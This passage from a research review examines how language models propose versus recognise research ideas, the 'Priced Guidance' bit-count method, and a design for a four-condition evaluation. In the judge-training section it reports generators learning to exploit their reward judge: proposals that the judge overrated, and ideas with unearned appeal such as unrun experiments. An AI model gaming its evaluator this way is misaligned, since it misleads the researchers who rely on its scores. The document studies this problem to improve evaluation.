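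Some of this rise was inevitable, because the true limitation came from the citing papers and the score measures similarity to those same papers. Human ratings do not have this flaw. For 100 papers, three raters compared ideas written from the paper alone with ideas that also used a limitation from ActLim-8B. On a scale of 1 to 5, the limitation raised relevance from 3.6 to 4.1 and specificity from 3.3 to 3.9. Novelty and feasibility each rose by 0.1, which could be chance.

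*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect from supplying the research question. The researchers took each question from a machine-learning paper published in 2025, removed its key ideas, had models write a proposal, and scored how well the proposal matched the closest 2025 paper. Qwen2.5-14B scored 51.3 out of 100 when given only the earlier papers that had inspired the work, 62.6 when given only the question, and 63.0 when given both. A test that supplies the question leaves out much of what a researcher working alone would have to decide.

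### Training a model to propose

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anything that can check a solution can also find one, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. The gap between proposing and recognising is therefore the amount of search required, so the gap is not fixed in principle. In research, the check is only an approximate judgement of quality, so searching with it raises the expected quality of a proposal but does not guarantee a good one.

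Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to propose better limitations from the start, so that the search needed less work. They first trained it on targets from papers published between 2017 and 2023. The model then wrote 16 limitations per paper, and they continued training on those that matched a target at 0.6 or above. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward favoured close matches, coverage of different targets and little repetition.

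| Version | Graded recall | Specific matches only |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.204 | 0.079 |
| Trained on later-pursued limitations | 0.352 | 0.171 |
| Also trained on its own best attempts | 0.410 | 0.226 |
| After reinforcement learning (ActLim-8B) | 0.452 | 0.241 |

These scores come from GLM-5.2, which played no part in the training. The best untrained system, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had a graded recall of 0.262. On computer vision papers, a field absent from the training data, ActLim-8B scored 0.314 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 0.252. Qwen3-8B was evidently capable of writing much better limitations than it did before training.

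The source of the training data mattered more than training itself. Zhao and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3-8B on the same 1,240 papers, each with limitations from a different source. The version trained on limitations that authors had stated about their own work had a graded recall of 0.193, no better than the untrained model. Training on reviewers' criticisms gave 0.219, on deliberately planted flaws 0.236, and on limitations from later papers 0.353. Untrained models may therefore score poorly partly because they write the kinds of limitations that authors and reviewers usually write.

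The trained model's criticisms are also more precise. Qwen3-32B wrote that DoRA's decomposition was somewhat heuristic, while ActLim-8B identified the column-wise normalisation as arbitrary and explained why. Human annotators preferred ActLim-8B's limitations to GPT-4 Turbo's in 70 comparisons and the reverse in 41, with 9 ties. They did not clearly prefer ActLim-8B to the version before reinforcement learning (59 to 50, with 11 ties), so the gain in graded recall from that last stage may not matter much to a reader.

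Selecting among the model's own attempts helped less than further training. After the first round of training, the model wrote ten sets of three limitations for each paper, and the researchers kept the set it gave the highest average token probability. This raised graded recall from 0.352 to 0.371, well below the 0.452 that ActLim-8B reached with further training. But a high probability mostly means that a text is typical of the model. The researchers did not ask the model which set was best, so the result does not show whether its ability to recognise good limitations could have improved its proposals. The effect of training on selection is also unknown, because ActLim-8B was not among the ten models tested on both selection and generation.

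### Training a generator with a judge

Tong and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter citation judge to train models to generate research ideas. The generators read a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with the other seven, and an idea's reward was the share of these comparisons it won.

Three language models voted on whether the trained or the untrained generator produced the idea with more potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time, and the trained 4-billion-parameter one won 76.5%. On papers from later in the year than the training papers, they won 83.0% and 76.0% of the time.

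Most of this gain did not depend on training the judge on citations. When an untrained Qwen3-4B supplied the rewards, the larger generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons. It would have won about half with no improvement, so the untrained judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points.

The graders were also too similar to the reward judge. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro received the same instructions as that judge, to decide which of two papers had more citations. A generator trained to score well with one such judge may learn habits that raise its scores with others without producing better research. One grader preferred an idea partly because it was better branded. The abstracts could also report successful experiments that nobody had run. Together, the three graders were right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but nobody had written those papers to score well with a language model.

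The three models that voted on the ideas were also the opponents in a further comparison, so each had a vote on its own ideas. The larger generator's average win rate against them rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after it. The trained generator won more often than not against GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but lost to Gemini 3 Pro, which it beat 43.0% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained models directly on proposals reconstructed from published papers instead of using a judge's reward. Qwen2.5-14B's score for matching later research rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students with reviewing experience then compared its proposals with ones derived from published papers on the same question. The model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10.

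Running the proposals gives a firmer test. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models proposed changes to how a small language model was trained, and an agent carried them out. Each proposal's gain was the reduction in the small model's prediction error. Running every proposal while training Qwen3.8-27B would have cost millions of dollars, so GPT-6 Sol used a set of earlier results to predict the gains, and these predictions served as the reward.

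| Proposer | Average measured gain |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 earlier results | 6.2 |
| Trained Qwen3.8-27B | 17.1 |

The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, on tasks held out from training. A smaller model trained using GPT-6 Sol's predictions and 200 real experiments made better proposals than GPT-6 Sol did. This is evidence that a model's judgements can contain information that it does not use in its own proposals. However, GPT-6 Sol correctly ranked only 61 to 69% of pairs of the trained model's proposals.

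GPT-6 Sol stayed that accurate only because the researchers periodically ran the proposals it rated highest and gave it the results. When they left its records unchanged, its accuracy on pairs fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end, worse than guessing, because the proposer had learned to suggest changes that GPT-6 Sol overrated. The citation judge that Tong and colleagues used also stayed fixed throughout training, and a similar decline could have gone unnoticed because they had no real outcomes to check its ratings against.

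### Cases without a gap

Outside research, some tests of both abilities on the same items find little or no gap. On planning problems, listing possible answers raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score no more than guessing would explain. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and regularly tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could tell a true version from a false one. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. With more training, this gap usually closed, although it persisted in the smallest Phi-4 model. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state the facts faster than the ability to verify them.

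GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real facts. Both could state and verify recent share prices, which many sources report. For facts with less coverage, they could often verify an answer but not state it, and for the most obscure facts they could do neither. A model can therefore show no gap either because it can do both or because it can do neither.

The gap can also be wider when the situation determines the answer less clearly. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares choosing a suitable response to a user with writing one. Models were better at choosing by 7 percentage points when the user's preferences were established, 36 points when the user had revised them and 45 points when they were uncertain. When the researchers supplied the right strategy, the models carried it out on 95% of turns, so the difficulty was in deciding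 what to do. Research decisions are more like the uncertain case than the established one.

Repeated exposure closes the gap for a fact but cannot do so for a new research direction, because nobody has written the direction down yet. A model can still learn what kinds of shortcoming tend to lead to new research. ActLim-8B was trained on limitations of papers published up to 2023, and its performance improved on papers from 2024 and 2025, although Qwen3-8B's original training data may have included some of those later papers.

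## How much information a supplied option carries

Zhao and colleagues improved a model's research ideas by giving it a limitation to work from, but they did not measure how much of the final idea the limitation revealed. In *Priced Guidance*, Kaiyue Wen, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang measure this kind of help in bits.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one object among about a million. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, asked the stronger Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions while working on problems in mathematics, science and programming. The answers, which carry at most ten bits, closed 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on standard tests and 7 to 38% on harder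 ones.

In that game, every answer counts as one bit, even if the small model could have predicted it. Wen and colleagues count fewer bits for answers to which the model already assigned a high probability.

### The price of an answer

The model under test, which they call the generator, tries to work out the main idea of a paper it has not seen. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper. They proceed as follows:

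1. The generator asks a multiple-choice question about the idea. It writes the possible answers itself and gives each one a probability.
2. The guide selects an answer.
3. The generator pays −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had given to that answer.
4. The generator asks another question or submits an idea, which a judge compares with the summary.

An answer with a probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit of help, one with a probability of 1/8 as 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 as about 10. The generator receives only the guide's choice of answer, so the guide can have full access to the paper without giving any help that isn't counted against the generator. Inconsistency in the judge is also counted, so an idea that passes two out of three evaluations adds another 0.58 bits.

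The paper illustrates this with invented probabilities for ResNet, an image-recognition network whose layers learn corrections to their input while shortcuts carry the input past them unchanged. The generator's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to language processing, 0.30 to computer vision and 0.25 to robotics. The guide selects computer vision, which supplies −log₂ 0.30 = 1.74 bits. Two more answers bring the total to 7.38 bits, and the generator submits the right idea. If it had assigned computer vision a probability of 0.90, the first answer would have supplied only 0.15 bits.

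Adding the bits for each answer is equivalent to multiplying the answers' probabilities. A total of 7.38 bits means the three selected answers had a combined probability of 0.006, or about 1 in 167.

### From bits to a chance of success

The same generator can also run without a guide, by drawing each answer at random according to its own probabilities. Wen and colleagues prove that if guided runs cost K bits on average, an unguided run produces an acceptable idea with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. In full, where K now stands for the cost of a single run and E for the average over guided runs:

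P(unguided success) ≥ E[2⁻ᴷ] ≥ 2^(−E[K])

The proof compares a guided run with a replay that has no guide. The replay keeps the outcomes of all chance events in the generator's own reasoning, so what the generator does depends only on the answers it receives. In the ResNet example, it has a 0.006 chance of drawing the same three answers that the guide selected. If it does, it goes through the same steps and submits the same idea, which the judge is as likely to accept as before. Other routes to an acceptable idea can only increase the chance of success. Averaging over all guided runs gives the first inequality.

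The second inequality holds because converting the average number of bits to a probability gives a lower figure than converting each run's bits and then averaging the probabilities. Two runs that take 2 and 10 bits correspond to probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001, which average about 0.125. Their average of 6 bits corresponds to a probability of 0.016.

The theorem lets researchers study events too rare to observe. Nobody could run a model often enough to see it produce an idea with a one-in-a-trillion chance, but researchers can estimate from a single guided run how much help the model would need to produce it.

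The result is only a minimum, and an earlier method went wrong by treating a similar figure as an estimate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested that method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. An agent writes several possible next steps, ordered from most to least probable, and an expert takes the first useful one. Taking step number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, so even the agent's most probable step counts as 1 bit. On a task with five decisions where any step would work, the method would put the success rate at no more than 1/32, or about 3%, when the true rate is 100%. In tests with agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the actual success rates.

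Priced Guidance does not assign a fixed number of bits to each selection. If the generator gives the selected answer a probability of 0.95, the selection counts as only 0.07 bits. But this method, too, counts only the routes that guided runs took.

### The cost of 87 recent ideas

Wen and colleagues tested five generators on 87 deep-learning papers from 1 May to 6 September 2026. Each had topped the daily paper list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To exclude papers whose content the models might have already learned, the researchers gave the models only the titles and dropped any paper that a model could largely describe. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summaries, Claude Fable 5 acted as the guide, and GPT-5.5 was the judge.

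Every generator began with the same questions, which followed a tree of 3,035 deep-learning topics and then covered which of 11 types of contribution the paper made. The options at each step had equal probabilities. The generator then wrote its own questions. It could offer eight possible facts about the idea, or look for a missing keyword by asking what kind of concept it was and then offering 64 phrases. If none was right, it could get the first letters of the correct phrase, which added to the bit count. The guide could also return to an earlier question and have the generator continue from there again, which added about 5 bits for a second attempt.

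The judge applied two standards. Under the "Directional" standard, an idea had to be concrete and plausible, and match the paper's research direction and type of contribution. Under the stricter "Essence" standard, it also had to contain the paper's central object and the mechanism or principle that defines it.

One target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. Fable 5, as the generator, had identified the field after 11.9 bits and proposed a library of reusable skills after 32.8. By 48.2 bits it had added a common hub where a language model checks contributions, and the idea met the Directional standard. The idea still lacked the way SkillNet organises skills and the relations between them. The guide then led Fable 5 to the phrase "skill ontology", and the idea met the Essence standard at 64.1 bits, although it didn't mention that SkillNet creates some skills from code repositories.

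Under the Essence standard, Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits at the median, 69.9, slightly fewer than Opus 5 (70.4) and GPT-6 Astra (71.6). The open model GLM 5.3 needed 102.4. The leading models differed more on hard papers. To recover 80% of the papers, Fable 5.1 needed up to 104.3 bits per paper, Astra 111.0 and Opus 5 141.3. Under the Directional standard, Opus 5 had the lowest median of any single model, about 47.5 bits.

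If an idea takes 69.9 bits to specify, the generator has at least about a one in 10²¹ chance of producing it unaided. Reproducing a summary word for word would take GLM 5.3 a median of 1,147 bits, about 11 times as many as it needs for the essence of an idea.

### Where the bits went

For the 74 papers on which Opus 5 met the Essence standard, the paper breaks the cost down by type of question.

| What the generator paid for | Average cost in bits |
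|---|---|
| Research field | 11.6 |
| Type of contribution | 3.5 |
| Keywords | 43.7 |
| Other facts and corrections | 5.2 |
| Submissions, retries and the move to the stricter standard | 8.2 |
| Total | 72.2 |

Keywords account for 61% of the total information, and much of that conveyed concepts the model had not thought of. When the right phrase was among the 64 that Opus 5 offered, the guide needed about 12 bits on average to convey a keyword, including the choice of category. When the phrase was missing and the model needed letters, a keyword took about 38 bits. Only a fifth of the keywords needed letters, but they accounted for 45% of the keyword bits.

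### What made the cost fall

Combining models helped most on the main test. The ensemble picks Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Astra at random and runs only that model. Its cost for a paper is

−log₂[ (2^(−K₁) + 2^(−K₂) + 2^(−K₃)) / 3 ]

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the costs for the three models. If they are 50, 70 and 90 bits, the ensemble costs 51.6. It never costs more than 1.6 bits above the cheapest of the three, so it does well when different models are good at different papers. Its median under the Essence standard was 55.8 bits, 14.1 below Fable 5.1's. That raises the minimum chance of success about 18,000-fold.

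Some of this gain comes from luck, because three runs give three chances of a low bit count. Combining two runs of Opus 5 on a separate set of 40 papers lowered its Essence median only slightly, from 72.4 to 70.2 bits. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that differences between the models matter more than repeated runs.

The researchers tried other changes on the same 40 papers.

| Change | Generator | Standard | Median before | Median after |
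|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version, GLM 5.3 instead of 5.2 | GLM | Directional | 100.6 | 53.4 |
| Eight candidate ideas per submission instead of one | GPT-6 Astra | Directional | 63.7 | 53.1 |
| Eight candidate ideas per submission instead of one | GPT-6 Astra | Essence | 75.3 | 74.9 |
| A different way of summarising long histories | GPT-6 Astra | Essence | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| More reasoning | Claude Opus 5 | Directional | 45.0 | 54.6 |
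| More reasoning | Claude Fable 5.1 | Directional | 48.9 | 46.6 |
| Opus 5 as guide instead of Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Directional | 45.0 | 44.9 |

The two GLM versions share the same base model, so the large drop came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of general text. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training can make a model much better at proposing ideas. However, the measured information also falls if a generator states more accurate probabilities for the same ideas. The measurements do not show how much of GLM's improvement came from better proposals and how much from more accurate probabilities.

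Offering eight ideas at once helped Astra find the right direction but not the mechanism, partly because new submissions under the Essence standard contained only one idea in both versions.

### What a list of options supplies

Wen and colleagues do not apply their method to forced-choice probes. The calculation that follows is only an illustration of how it could work.

Suppose it takes 70 bits of information to reach an idea, and an evaluator puts the idea on a list with seven distractors. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The evaluator supplied the other 67 by writing the idea down. A model that always picked the right option would therefore show that it could provide only 3 of the 70 bits. A longer list makes little difference, since picking from 160 options takes 7.3 bits. The list would need about 10²¹ options for the choice to take all 70.

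More generally, let p be the chance that a single free proposal matches the reference option, and m the number of options on the list. Then

bits supplied by the list = log₂(1/p) − log₂ m

If p is 1/m, the list supplies no information, because the model is as likely to propose the option unaided as to pick it from the list by guessing. The table compares three cases.

| Reference option | Chance of proposing it | Options | Bits needed | Settled by choosing | Supplied by the list |
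|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step the model often proposes | 0.15 | 2 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Re-running the old model, if it rarely comes up | 0.001 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| The idea of a particular new paper | 2⁻⁷⁰ | 8 | 70 | 3 | 67 |

Most decisions within a project are probably closer to the first two rows than to the last. In Priced Guidance, the generator starts knowing only that the paper is about deep learning, and Opus 5 used about 15 bits just to identify the field and type of contribution. The team whose score fell to 31% already has a goal, a set of logs and a specific problem, which rule out almost everything a deep-learning paper could be about.

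A model that chooses imperfectly provides less than the full amount. If it picks the reference option from a pair with probability P, and the two options are equally likely to be the reference, its choice carries

1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

bits of information about which option that is. A selection accuracy of 80% gives 0.28 bits, and the 60% that Claude Fable 5 scored on the safety proposals gives 0.03.

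Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not how hard the choice is to make. Choosing between two close proposals settles one bit but may take more expertise than naming the right field, which settles many. A similar problem arises in memory tests, where people usually do better at recognition than at recall. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, gives the smaller number of alternatives as one of two standard reasons. But people can fail to recognise words that a good cue would let them recall, so having fewer alternatives does not always make up for a missing cue.

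### One particular idea and any good idea

The 67 bits in the illustration are a maximum, because the measured bit counts are upper limits. A better guide could reach the same idea in fewer bits, and Wen and colleagues consider their set of questions far from optimal. If a better procedure reached the 70-bit idea in 50 bits, the list of eight would have supplied 47. The study also capped spending at $50 for the generator and $15 each for the guide and the judge, so some failed attempts might have succeeded with more money. None of the five generators met even the Directional standard for the technical report on Kimi K3, a language model that combines many new techniques.

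The theorem also covers only the generator as the researchers built it, which draws answers to its own questions at random. It gives no minimum for the same model when someone asks it directly for a research idea. Language models wrote the summaries and judged the ideas, and the researchers noticed that some of the generators' ideas were vaguely worded, which could have helped them pass.

Knowing exactly how many bits it takes to specify a target idea would still reveal little about how often a model has good ideas, because many different ideas may be good. Suppose a million ideas are as good as the target, each takes 70 bits to specify, and no proposal matches more than one. The chance of proposing any one of them is about a million times the chance of proposing the target, so specifying one of them takes only about 50 bits. Language models write good prose even though any particular page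 of it would take thousands of bits to specify. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the number of bits for one target idea as a threshold that models must get below before they can produce good research ideas on their own.

Fable 5.1's results support the warning. Its median was 69.9 bits, yet Kanke's auditors rated 53% of the experiments it proposed as sound, valuable and new. Using many targets avoids dependence on a single idea. Zhong and colleagues did this by comparing proposals with everything a field published.

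The number of bits also doesn't measure the model's judgement. If a generator gave one excellent idea and a million poor ones the same small probability, the excellent one would carry about 20 bits, whether or not the generator could tell it from the rest. The bound of 2⁻ᴷ therefore applies only to coverage of a single idea.

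## Measuring both abilities at the same decision point

To estimate how far a forced-choice score overstates a model's unaided judgement, an evaluator has to give the model the same decision with and without a list of options. Parts of such a test already exist. Zhao and colleagues gave one model different amounts of help and scored all its ideas on the same scale, but the model never had to choose between options. Gao and colleagues compared a model's choices from its own questions with its choices from a mixed list, but neither list was guaranteed to contain a good question. A fuller test could combine these parts in four conditions.

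### The four conditions

The evaluator takes the record of a real research project, cuts it off at a decision point, and gives it to fresh copies of the model. The model has to settle on one next step in each condition:

1. Free proposal: the model writes the step it would take.
2. Own list: the model writes six different steps, and a fresh copy picks one of them.
3. Supplied list: the model picks from six steps that other people or models wrote, including the reference option.
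4. Mixed list: the model picks from three supplied steps, including the reference option, and three of its own, including the one it picked in the second condition.

Suppose the record comes from the team whose score fell to 31%. The model might propose reading fifty of the wrong answers and pick that step from its own list. From the supplied list, it might pick re-running the old model. The mixed list contains both steps, so the model has to compare its own idea with the one it missed.

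The record must be identical in all four conditions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that a slightly more specific research direction in the prompt could improve models' ideas. A hint in only one condition would therefore distort the comparison.

The steps also need a common format, or the model could lose points for leaving out details it wasn't asked to give. The blog post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a suitable format. Models had to guess the missing experiments in a partly hidden paper, and each proposal had to state what the experiment would change, what it would measure and what a result would establish. The evaluator can put supplied steps into the same format.

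If graders rate the free proposal and every step on the lists, the evaluator can make these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Supplied list minus free proposal | The overstatement, or the total help that the list gives |
| Best step on the model's own list | Coverage |
| Step picked from the own list minus the average step on it | Judgement on the model's own options |
| Own list minus free proposal | The gain from writing down several steps before choosing |
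| Supplied list minus own list | The help from having other people's options instead of one's own |
| Mixed list minus supplied list | Whether the model's own options improve its choice or mislead it |

The overstatement is the sum of two other rows: supplied list minus own list, and own list minus free proposal. If most of it comes from the second, the model could remove much of the gap by listing several possible steps before it acts.

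The model may fail to write six distinct steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a study by Si and colleagues in which only about 200 of 4,000 generated ideas were unique. The evaluator should keep repeated steps on the list, because replacing them with more varied ones would hide a weakness in the model's coverage.

### One scale for every step

Accuracy can't be compared with a quality rating, so all four conditions need the same scale. Each condition ends in a proposed action, so graders can score the value of that action regardless of its source. They shouldn't score agreement with the reference option, because that would penalise good actions that differ from it.

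Ratings by experienced researchers are the easier measure to collect. On the scale that Baig and colleagues used, the top score of 5 meant a proposal was comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher. Such ratings are noisy, and expert reviewers in the earlier study by Si and colleagues agreed only 56.1% of the time. Averaging several independent ratings reduces this noise, but it can't remove a mistake that most reviewers share, such as overrating ideas that sound novel.

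The alternative is to carry out each step and measure what follows. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, describe agents that suit this purpose. One part of the agent decides what to investigate and writes a work order, and a separate part carries it out. A final evaluation, which the agent never sees while it works, scores the finished result. Adapting their approach, the realised value of a step could be

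value(step) = E[quality at the end | step] − quality now

The first term is the expected quality of the project's best result if the same agent takes the step and then continues with a fixed budget. The second is the quality of the best result so far. The project's final result matters because, as Samanta and colleagues note, a failed experiment can rule out an important hypothesis, while an immediate improvement can lead to a dead end. For example, re-running the old model wouldn't raise the 31%, but it could save the team a week of pointless retraining.

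To compare steps fairly, the evaluator has to start each one from the same saved state. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) did this with agents that use software tools, running alternative decisions from one recorded state and then having the same model continue without randomness. Differences between the outcomes therefore came from the decision and its consequences. A single continuation can still turn out well by luck, so running several with some randomness would give a better estimate of the decision's expected value.

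Realised value also depends on the agent that does the work. A very capable agent may recover from a poor step within an hour, which makes poor and good steps look alike, while a weak agent may fail to carry out an excellent step. Running every step is feasible only for small experiments. A practical compromise is to rate all the steps, run a random sample, and check whether the higher-rated ones lead to better results.

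### What could bias the comparison

A grader who knows how a project ended can mistake luck for judgement, and this could happen with the Claude judge in Anthropic's test of next steps. Baig and colleagues avoided the problem by asking researchers to rate proposals that nobody had carried out. With finished projects, the evaluator has to hide everything after the decision point from the graders. Telling them to ignore the outcome may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether information about earlier evaluations changed a model's scores. In the case where it tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

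The supplied list can also introduce hindsight. Anthropic had a model read whole sessions, including how they ended, and write an "ideal" next step as a practical upper limit. Using that step as the reference option would give the tested model information that nobody had at the time. The supplied steps should come from people or models who saw only the same record as the tested model.

Language models used as graders can favour text from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in all combinations. It compared how much support the same family's answers received from different judges, so that a strong family would not look biased because its answers were good. Judges gave their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support on average, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points. The study used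 older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If a bias of that size carried over to research steps, a grader from the tested model's family could favour that model's free proposals enough to hide most of a 10-point overstatement.

Zhong and colleagues used an easily copied remedy: they chose a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, from outside the families of the six models they tested, and checked its decisions against those of human annotators. An evaluator who tests models from every major family can instead use the crossed design of Awuni and colleagues. Adding more judges is no substitute, because judges tend to make the same errors, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found.

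The tested model judges its own work in the mixed list, so the list should not reveal who wrote each step. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story constraints, which contain no clues from writing style. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, regardless of who had actually chosen them. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. A model that often picks its own step may not be biased, however, because its output may simply be better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes. Researchers can tell whether this is so from the value of the chosen steps, but not from how often the model chose its own.

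The reference option is also only one of several good answers. Zhao and colleagues supplemented their matching scores with human ratings that did not depend on the reference. Annotators judged 67% of the limitations GPT-4 Turbo proposed both true to the source paper and concrete enough to act on, despite the model's low matching score. In the four-condition test, graders should rate the reference option alongside the others without knowing which one it is. If they often prefer another option, the reference was weak.

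The choice of decision points matters as much as the choice of graders. Anthropic's main test used moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and its control set of moments when the researcher had done well gave a very different result. The evaluator should therefore choose decision points by a rule that ignores how they turned out. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* used such a rule. It extracted 13,271 decisions from the code histories of 599 machine-learning projects. The projects' researchers kept 76% of these decisions, later replaced 12% and dropped the rest. In the main test, models had to give the decision that followed the first one, two or three in a project, whether or not the researchers had kept it.

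Code histories show what researchers changed but often not the results that led them to change it. These projects also all ended in a published conference paper. Logs of complete research sessions, including sessions from failed projects, would be a better source if the evaluator could get them.

These projects also date from 2022 to 2025, so a recent model may have been trained on the resulting papers, which could inflate the measured gap. Davidson and colleagues found that models can often verify a fact they can't state, so partial memory of a paper would probably help a model more when choosing from the supplied list than when proposing its own option. Trehan and Chopra reduced this risk by using papers published between December 2025 and February 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the models they tested. Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before any of the target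 papers appeared.

Cutoff dates and a model's own word are not always reliable evidence of whether it has seen a paper. The blog post on safety papers initially reported wrong cutoff dates, and when models were asked whether they recognised each paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it recognised one that came out after its release. A commenter suggested a better check, which is to give a model only the paper's title and author names, ask it to recall as many details as it can, and compare its answers with those of a model that could not have seen the paper. Using unpublished private records is safer still.

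### How many decision points the test needs

With the 92 pairs of the safety-proposal test, the 95% margin of error for a score of 60% is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.10

or about 10 points either side, as Baig and colleagues also report. This is too wide to detect most plausible differences between conditions.

Giving each model the same decision points in every condition helps, because some decisions are easy and others are hard in all of them. Suppose graders count a step as good if its average rating is at least 4 out of 5. Only the points where one condition produces a good step and the other doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Let D be the share of such points and d the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The number of decision points needed is approximately

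n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose the supplied list alone leads to a good step at 25% of points and the free proposal alone does at 15%. Then D is 0.40 and d is 0.10, and the formula gives 306 decision points. A slightly more exact version gives 312, so the test needs about 310.

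| Difference to detect | Share of points where conditions disagree | Decision points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | about 150 |
| 10 points | 40% | about 310 |
| 5 points | 40% | about 1,250 |

With 92 decision points and 40% disagreement, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. If the evaluator used different decision points for the two conditions, they would need about 385 per condition, or 770 in total, to detect a difference between 60% and 50%.

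The calculation assumes that the decision points are independent. Points from one project often aren't, since a model that misunderstands the project may go wrong at all of them. In the test on partly hidden safety papers, the models' combined proposals recovered all eight missing findings of one paper but only two of seven from another, and scores varied more between papers than between models. If each project supplies m decision points, and the differences between conditions at two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

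1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five points per project and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the evaluator would need about 434 points from 87 projects.

For a fixed budget, it is usually better to add decision points than to add repetitions at each one. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) found a similar pattern in training software agents, where spreading a fixed number of alternative actions over more decision points worked at least as well as trying more alternatives at fewer points. However, each setting had only one training run.

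Human grading would be the main expense. Baig and colleagues gave each researcher 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each. At that rate, rating the free proposal and all 12 listed steps once at each of 310 decision points would take about 400 hours. Rating only the four chosen steps would take at most 124 hours, but the evaluator could not measure coverage.

### Three invented sets of results

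The next table uses invented numbers to show how to read the test. They give the percentage of 310 decision points at which each model took a good step. The last column instead gives the percentage at which the model's own list contained at least one good step. Every supplied list contains a good step, and a random pick from it would be good 40% of the time.

| Invented model | Free proposal | Own list | Supplied list | Mixed list | Good step on own list |
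|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 40% | 80% | 62% | 75% |
| B | 74% | 78% | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| C | 35% | 40% | 80% | 79% | 45% |

A forced-choice probe would give all three models the same score. For models A and C, that score would overstate their unaided performance by 45 points. A and C also score the same on their own lists, so only the last two columns show what each one does badly.

Model C judges well but proposes too narrowly. Its own list has a good step at only 45% of decision points, and it picks a good one in 89% of those cases. It does almost as well with the mixed list as with the supplied one, so it rarely picks one of its own weaker proposals over a better option. Asking it to choose more carefully from its own lists would gain at most five percentage points. It needs more varied proposals, perhaps from another model or a colleague.

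Model A often proposes a good step but fails to choose it. Its list contains a good step at 75% of decision points, but it picks one in only 53% of those cases. Its score falls from 80% to 62% when its own proposals replace half of the supplied options. It is better at rejecting bad supplied options than its own bad proposals, so an outside reviewer would help it more than a longer list.

Model B's forced-choice score is close to its unaided score. It scores higher on the mixed list than on the supplied list, so it contributes good steps that the supplied list lacked and recognises them. If its free proposal had scored clearly above the supplied list, the probe would have understated its ability.

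The 95% interval for its six-point gap runs from about 0 to 12 points if the free proposal and the supplied list disagree at 30% of the decision points. The evaluator could then rule out an overstatement like that of models A and C, but would need a larger test to distinguish a five-point gap from no gap.
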